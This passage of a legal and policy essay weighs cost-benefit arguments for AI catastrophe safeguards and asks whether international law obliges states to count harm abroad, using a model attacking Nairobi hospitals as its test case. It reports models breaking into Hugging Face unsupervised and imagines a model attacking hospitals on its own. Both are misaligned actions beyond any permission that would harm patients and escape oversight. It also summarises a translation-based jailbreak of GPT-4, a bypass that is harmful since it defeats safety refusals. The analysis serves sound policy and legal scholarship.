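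Poor countries are at a further disadvantage because governments usually base the value of a life on what their own citizens would pay to reduce their risk of death, and people with less money can pay less. A country with a tenth of America's population that valued each life at a tenth of the American figure would get a hundredth of the benefit. The package would be worth $6.5 billion to that country, or $80 billion on the optimistic assumptions. It would have little reason to act alone, even though an extinction would kill all its people too.

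Each country also has a reason to let another fund safeguards. If the United States funds one that protects everyone, Illinois and Kenya benefit without paying for it. International agreements can solve this problem, but they are hard to negotiate, so an argument that depends on a coalition is less secure than one that holds for a single country.

### Can anyone know the probabilities?

The most serious objection is that the calculation starts with numbers nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are mostly guesses. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids by studying small ones. Forecasters have no comparable record or reliable theory for human extinction from AI.

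Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent. The AI expert at the 75th percentile said 12 percent, which was at least a hundred times the estimate at the 25th percentile of the group with strong forecasting records.

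Forecasters' track records can't settle who is right, because exaggerating very small risks hardly hurts a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who makes the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, reliably showing that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

How much this weakens the argument depends on the margin for error. In the cautious calculation, the $400 billion package must lower the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about one in 1,600, to break even. If the true reduction is a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, the benefit falls to about $65 billion, far less than the package costs. Jones finds the same sensitivity. The best amount to spend was zero in a third of his simulations, and it is also zero if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and his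 other main assumptions stay the same.

Shulman and Thornley have a good reply for pandemics, one that doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe occur about once a century. Lowering the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost. There is no similar reply for AI, although AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the package.

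The cost estimate also combines measures that a government could buy separately, and some may be worth much less than others. Adopting one measure can also reduce the benefit of another. In one of Shulman and Thornley's illustrations, safer laboratory research and better detection of pathogens would each halve a 1 percent risk. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point, and the second removes a quarter of a point.

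Uncertainty about probabilities matters less for a legal threshold than for a spending decision. California's law requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material", and a developer can judge that without choosing between estimates of 0.38 and 3 percent. An official deciding whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion needs a much better estimate.

None of these calculations supports protecting the patients in Nairobi. The argument from citizens' own lives works because a global catastrophe would kill Americans along with everyone else. Preventing an attack that can only kill people in Kenya saves no American lives, so it counts for zero in the calculation.

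Cost-benefit analysis can include harm to people abroad. Shulman and Thornley support counting what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, which can include the welfare of people in other countries. If Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year, the government could justify spending about $1.7 billion annually. The government could also count foreign lives directly. The Biden administration did something similar when it included harm abroad in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide, but President Trump withdrew that estimate in January 2025.

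### Safeguards that protect everyone, and safeguards that do not

A narrow definition does little harm if the safeguards developers adopt under it protect everyone anyway. Training a model to refuse to attack hospitals usually does this, because a developer would normally have to do extra work to make the model refuse to attack hospitals in Ohio but not in Nairobi.

Filters can work the same way. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters applied whether or not the customer or the possible victims were American.

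A model can treat places differently without anyone intending it. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that code from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had serious security flaws 19 percent of the time under normal conditions. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27 percent. CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of the model's training. A developer that tested only with domestic examples would miss a problem like this.

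Testing in one language leaves a similar gap, because safeguards that work in that language may fail in others. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they tried several of these languages for each request, GPT-4 complied with 79 percent of the requests, compared with less than 1 percent in English.

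Companies can also limit access by country. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023 after the Italian privacy regulator objected, and restored access about four weeks later. Blocking users by nationality is harder, so Anthropic had to block everyone after the June 2026 export order.

Limits like these depend on where the user is, but the victims may be somewhere else. Blocking users in Kenya does not protect Kenyan hospitals from a criminal in Ohio, and it could prevent the hospitals' own security staff from using the model to find weaknesses. The block would also not stop the attack in the hospital test case, because no human user directs that attack.

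Defenses at the target are the most local. A software fix may be available worldwide, but it protects only the computers that have it. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack two months before the attack in May 2017. WannaCry still disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public health service, largely because many of their computers lacked the fix. A government that helped only its own hospitals install fixes would leave hospitals elsewhere exposed to the same model.

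Monitoring is local too, and it can be expensive. Shulman and Thornley's package includes a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. A network covering the United States would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. That is about $122 billion over a decade, more than a third of the package's itemized cost. Shulman and Thornley mention a global version among measures that would together place extreme costs on people alive today. For that version, the United States might have to pay other countries to let it monitor their water.

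Even a government that counted only American lives might want to pay for some of that foreign monitoring. A network confined to American wastewater can't detect a virus until it reaches the United States. If deaths double every week, a warning that came three weeks earlier from Jakarta or Nairobi would arrive when the worldwide death toll was an eighth as high.

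## Does international law require states to count harm abroad?

International law requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm in other states, such as sixty deaths in a foreign hospital. But no rule prescribes how a statute must define a catastrophe, and governments disagree about whether the duty covers harm done through computers. A law that counted only domestic deaths would probably not breach international law by itself, though the state might still have to guard against deaths abroad in some other way.

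### Where the no-harm rule comes from

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave the fullest recent statement of the no-harm rule in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). The judges traced the rule to a dispute over a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitrate, and in *Trail Smelter* (1941) the tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible for the damage even though a private company ran the smelter.

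In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. It said a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

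In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorized on a river the two countries share. The Court described prevention as a duty to use all available means to avoid significant damage to a neighbour's environment. It found that Uruguay had authorized the mills without first giving the required notice. It did not find that Uruguay had failed to prevent pollution, and the mill already operating stayed open.

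The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned these ideas into a procedure in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Under the articles, a state must assess the possible harm across its borders before it authorizes a hazardous activity, and it must notify and consult the states at risk, which have no veto. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). They still carry weight as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them and believe they must.

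### What the duty requires of a state that hosts AI developers

A state breaches the no-harm rule if it knew or should have known of a risk of significant harm and failed to act with due diligence, meaning the care reasonably expected of a state in its position. The occurrence of harm is not enough to establish a breach.

It is easier now than a year ago to show that a state knew of the danger from AI. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a government can hardly claim that it could not foresee an unsupervised cyberattack. In *Corfu Channel*, the judges would not presume that Albania knew of the danger just because it controlled the territory, but they gave weight to the close watch it kept on the channel. A government that tests models for hacking skill is keeping a similar watch. This could tempt a government to stop testing, but the International Court of Justice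 now expects states to seek the scientific information they need to assess a danger, as far as their resources allow.

According to the Commission's commentary, significant harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. An attack that killed twelve patients in Nairobi would easily meet that test but fall far below California's threshold. A casualty threshold can therefore leave out harm that the no-harm rule covers, even in a law with no territorial limit.

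According to *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023), how much care a state must take depends on factors including its knowledge, its capacity to act, its control over the source of the danger, and how likely and severe the harm is. Because probability and severity are considered together, an unlikely disaster can require as much care as a likely accident. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, likewise treats a low probability of disastrous impacts as a risk in its resolution on the environment beyond national borders. The United States, which is rich and hosts most of the leading developers, would have to do more than a country with one small laboratory.

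Under the climate opinion, states also exercise care through legislation, administrative procedures, enforcement and vigilance, covering private companies as well as public bodies. For AI, Luo (2026) proposes that states act partly through cloud and computing providers, because they can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. The state would meet its own duty by regulating these companies. Luo doesn't claim that international law binds them directly.

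Suppose a company trains a model in California and runs it in a data centre in Ireland, and the model attacks hospitals in Nairobi. The International Law Commission treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, so the United States and Ireland could each have a duty for what happens on their own soil. If the company instead publishes the model's weights and somebody runs them in Kenya, neither country can stop the attack. The question would then be whether the United States took enough care before the release.

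### Must the consequences be physical?

The 2001 articles apply only to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". This phrase was meant to exclude harm from economic policy, such as a rise in interest rates that ruins exporters in a neighbouring country. The commentary adds that the harm must flow from a physical quality of the activity itself. In its example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons will explode by accident, but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in a war, because stockpiling does not by itself lead to war.

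This example makes the articles hard to apply to AI. A developer could argue that writing and running software has no dangerous physical quality. Kenya could reply that the consequences were physical, because a ventilator stopped and a patient died. That reply seems stronger when a model acts on its own, since the activity then causes the harm directly, as it would if the stockpile exploded. If a criminal uses the model as a weapon, the commentary supports the developer's state. The articles would probably not cover a model that emptied a million savings accounts without damaging any equipment.

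The phrase limits only the articles, so none of this settles what customary law requires. The judges in *Corfu Channel* imposed no such condition. Costa Rica says in its national position on international law in cyberspace that the duty to prevent cross-border harm extends to non-physical harm, including harm done through information technology.

### A criminal's act, or the model's own

*Corfu Channel* is the better precedent when a person misuses a model. Albania was responsible for failing to warn of the mines, whoever laid them, so a state could be responsible for tolerating a known danger even if it has no connection to the criminal. But the rule refers to acts contrary to the rights of other *states*, and a private gang does not normally owe Kenya duties under international law. Many lawyers therefore ask whether the act would have violated Kenya's rights if the host state had done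 it. A cyberattack that killed sixty hospital patients surely would have violated those rights.

When the model acts without instructions, *Trail Smelter* is closer. Fumes have no intentions, and nobody at the smelter had to want the damage.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written at the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says that states "arguably" have a duty of care covering harm abroad from both misuse and malfunction. It also warns that an agent's actions aren't directly attributable to a state and may be unpredictable. Attribution is less of an obstacle than it sounds because, as the International Court of Justice explained for greenhouse gases, a state that fails to regulate private companies is responsible for its own failure, even if their conduct isn't attributed to it. Unpredictability is the better defense, at least for a kind of behavior that no developer or tester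 has seen before.

### The dispute over cyberspace

The most contested question is whether any of this binds states in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not" knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts through information technology, but presented this as a voluntary norm. In 2021 the United States said it had not found the state practice needed to show that due diligence is a general legal obligation, and Britain took a similar view of cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands think the duty is binding. The African Union, which includes Kenya, took the same view in a 2024 common position.

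The disagreement matters because the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, is among the governments that doubt the duty. No single state can veto a customary rule, but customary law depends on what states do, and a good deal of the practice in this field comes from the United States and Britain.

Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, try to avoid the problem by describing a patchwork of protective duties instead of a single cyber rule. These duties include *Corfu Channel* and the no-harm rule. If those rules apply to every activity, nobody needs to prove separately that they apply to computers. *A general obligation of due diligence* (2024) objects that this is the old argument in a different form, since it still derives binding duties for all activities from a few broad principles. That objection has some merit, but governments that want an exception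 for computers ought to explain why a death caused by code should count for less than crop damage caused by smoke, and few have tried.

Even lawyers who accept the duty disagree about when it begins. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by a group of international lawyers, accepts a duty to stop a harmful cyber operation that a state knows about, but most of the group rejected a general duty to take preventive measures. On that view, the United States would have to help stop an attack on Nairobi's hospitals once it knew about the attack, but would not have to make developers test for the danger beforehand, which is the main purpose of a frontier AI law.

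### Human rights across borders

The no-harm rule is a duty states owe each other, while human rights treaties create duties to individuals. These include a duty to protect life from private companies, but they usually cover only people within a state's "jurisdiction". A patient in Nairobi, who is not in American territory or custody, comes within American jurisdiction only if control over the source of the harm is enough to establish it.

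In a 2017 advisory opinion, OC-23/17, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that people abroad fall within a state's jurisdiction if their rights are violated by an activity that the state controls on its territory. In *Sacchi* (2021), sixteen children complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child about the emissions of five countries. The committee adopted a similar test and added that the harm must have been reasonably foreseeable, but it rejected the complaint because the children had not gone to the national courts first.

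The European Court of Human Rights refused to follow in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024). Six young people in Portugal had sued 33 European states over climate change. The judges dismissed the claims against the 32 foreign states, partly because basing jurisdiction on control over emissions would have made each state answerable to people almost anywhere in the world. A lawyer for the Nairobi patients could argue that one company's model is a much narrower source of harm than a continent's emissions. That might persuade some judges, but the Court's worry about open-ended duties also applies to a model with a billion users.

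On the same day, the Court found that Switzerland had violated the rights of older Swiss women by doing too little about climate change. A European state may therefore owe its own residents protection from a global danger. If it met that duty by regulating how companies build their models, Kenyans would also benefit, but they would have no rights against that state.

The most relevant treaty for an American developer is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors it, interprets the right to life as covering activities on a state's territory, including corporate activities, that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on people abroad. The committee's interpretations aren't binding, and the United States has long maintained that the Covenant doesn't apply outside its territory. The International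 Court of Justice has held instead that the Covenant applies where a state exercises jurisdiction abroad, but in its climate opinion it declined to decide when a state does so.

| Treaty | Body and source | Is control over the source of harm enough? | Does the treaty bind the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Convention on Human Rights | Inter-American Court, OC-23/17 | Yes, with a causal link | No |
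| Convention on the Rights of the Child | UN committee, *Sacchi* | Yes, if the harm was foreseeable | No |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Human Rights Committee, General Comment 36 | Yes, if the effect is direct and foreseeable | Yes, though it denies that the treaty applies abroad |
| European Convention on Human Rights | European Court, *Duarte Agostinho* | No | No |

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

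The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI does not clearly create a duty to people abroad. Article 4 requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations, so it does not settle the disagreement between the courts. Article 16 requires measures to assess and reduce risks to human rights but doesn't specify whose. Read literally, that includes a Kenyan's right to life, but a party could say it has no human rights obligation to Kenyans. Article 25 addresses other countries most directly. It requires parties to share relevant information about serious effects on human rights with one another "as appropriate", but only encourages them to include non-parties such as Kenya, which has not signed the treaty. AI uses that protect national security can also fall outside the treaty.

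Parties can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or address the risks by other measures. The EU's declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, covers companies that market or use AI systems "in the European Union" and commits the EU to apply the principles to them through the AI Act. The Act's market-based definition of systemic risk would then largely determine which harms count. A European company that offered a system only in Kenya would seem to fall outside the declaration.

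The treaty is not in force. It had 21 signatories in October 2026, among them the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on May 15. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and would take effect at least three months after that, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the treaty still needs all three ratifications from members.

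### Does the duty cover extinction?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the boldest claim for existing law. They argue that states must already regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. The argument has three main steps:

1. The right to life requires a state to protect people from threats that don't come from other humans. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to natural disasters, so it should also apply to a model that nobody controls.
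2. The threat need not be certain or imminent. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible, and courts have applied similar reasoning to waste sites and reservoirs near people's homes.
3. A state is responsible for threats to life that start on its territory and take effect in another country. For this they rely on OC-23/17.

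The first step is convincing, but the second is harder to support because a waste site is a known kind of danger, while experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all. Druzin and colleagues cite the Human Rights Committee's decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), about islanders whose homes the sea may make unlivable in 10 to 15 years, to show that a threat can count even if it is years away. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act, and a government could make the same argument about AI.

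The paper's claim that the third step "clearly" applies to AI is too strong after *Duarte Agostinho*. This hardly matters for extinction, though, because a state's duty to its own people would be enough.

The Court's climate opinion gives only limited support to the argument that states must count harm abroad from AI. Its demanding standard of care rests on decades of scientific reports that governments have accepted, and AI has nothing comparable. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI could in time produce such reports. The judges also held that any state, injured or not, may invoke the duty to protect the climate, because every state has an interest in the atmosphere. One can make the same argument about human survival, but the Court limited its reasoning to shared parts of the environment. A claim over an attack on hospitals in Nairobi would therefore be for Kenya to bring, as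 the injured state.

Other scholars doubt that existing law is enough. Maroz, in *Principles of Responsible State Behavior*, argues that current rules may not cover all the risks of AI and advocates a UN treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that many researchers find existing international efforts, including the Council of Europe's convention, insufficient. A call for a treaty is compatible with states already having duties, but it suggests that those duties are too vague to guide a legislature.

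### Would a territorial limit breach the duty?

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with the words "in the United States" after "50 people", Kenya could not show a breach of the no-harm rule from those words alone. The rule applies to everything a state does about a danger, and the United States would still have criminal laws against hacking, export controls and its own testing of models. California's law would count too, because international law treats the acts of a state's regional governments as the state's own.

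The gap would be more serious if the act also overrode the state laws, because Congress would then have removed safeguards that covered people abroad. If federal officials also knew of a danger to foreign hospitals and did not use their other powers to address it, Kenya would have a good argument that the United States had failed to exercise due diligence. The breach would be the failure to respond, and the narrow definition would be evidence of it.

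Lawyers disagree about whether Kenya would have to wait for an attack before claiming that another state had breached its duty. A report from Roma Tre University (2025) says that a state can be responsible for a lack of diligence even if no harm follows, because the duty concerns its conduct. The International Court of Justice gave this view some support when it said that a finding of responsibility doesn't depend on damage. But in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. If that reasoning applied to AI, a state could keep a narrow law for years without breaching its duty.

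Article 15 of the 2001 articles does forbid states from discriminating by nationality, residence or place of injury when they give people at risk access to their courts and other procedures. An American law that let victims of an AI disaster sue only if they were hurt in the United States would conflict with this rule. The rule wouldn't prevent a law from using a territorial harm definition only to determine which risks a company must report, because that gives nobody access to a court.

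Counting foreign deaths doesn't guarantee compliance either. Article 17 of the 2001 articles requires a state to notify others of an emergency without delay, and the climate opinion treats notification, where appropriate, as part of due diligence. California's law counts sixty deaths in Nairobi but doesn't clearly require anyone to warn Kenya. If federal officials learned that the model was about to attack again and kept quiet, their silence would resemble *Corfu Channel* much more than a territorial limit does.

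### Why Kenya would struggle to enforce it

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels and mining harbours. To sue the United States there, Kenya would need American consent or a treaty that sent such disputes to the Court, and no AI treaty does. A claim against Germany or the Netherlands would have better prospects, since both accept the Court's jurisdiction with some conditions. The EU can't be sued there, because only states can be parties.

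Even if Kenya won, it would receive compensation only if it could show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the failure to regulate and the deaths. In the *Bosnia* case, the judges found that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but awarded no money because nobody could show that Serbia's efforts would have stopped it. Kenya would likewise have to prove that better American rules would have prevented the attack, which would be hard if even the developer couldn't explain why its model had attacked a hospital.

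Collecting an award can take decades. In 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for the damage in the Corfu Channel. Albania paid $2 million in 1996 under a settlement. Kenya could take countermeasures, such as suspending some of its obligations to the United States, but it depends on American trade and aid far more than the United States depends on Kenya. The United States could also veto any Security Council action to enforce an award.

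The patients' families have even fewer options. The United States does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and when it ratified the Covenant, it declared that people could not enforce the treaty's main provisions directly in American courts. International human rights law doesn't bind the developer. That leaves an ordinary lawsuit, with a dispute over which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that liability rules confined to one country are a poor fit for AI, and looks at alternatives such as the international conventions on nuclear accidents, which make a plant's operator liable without proof of fault. Shared compensation funds are another possibility. Tran does not propose a specific scheme for AI, because governments competing to build the most powerful models are unlikely to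 agree on one.
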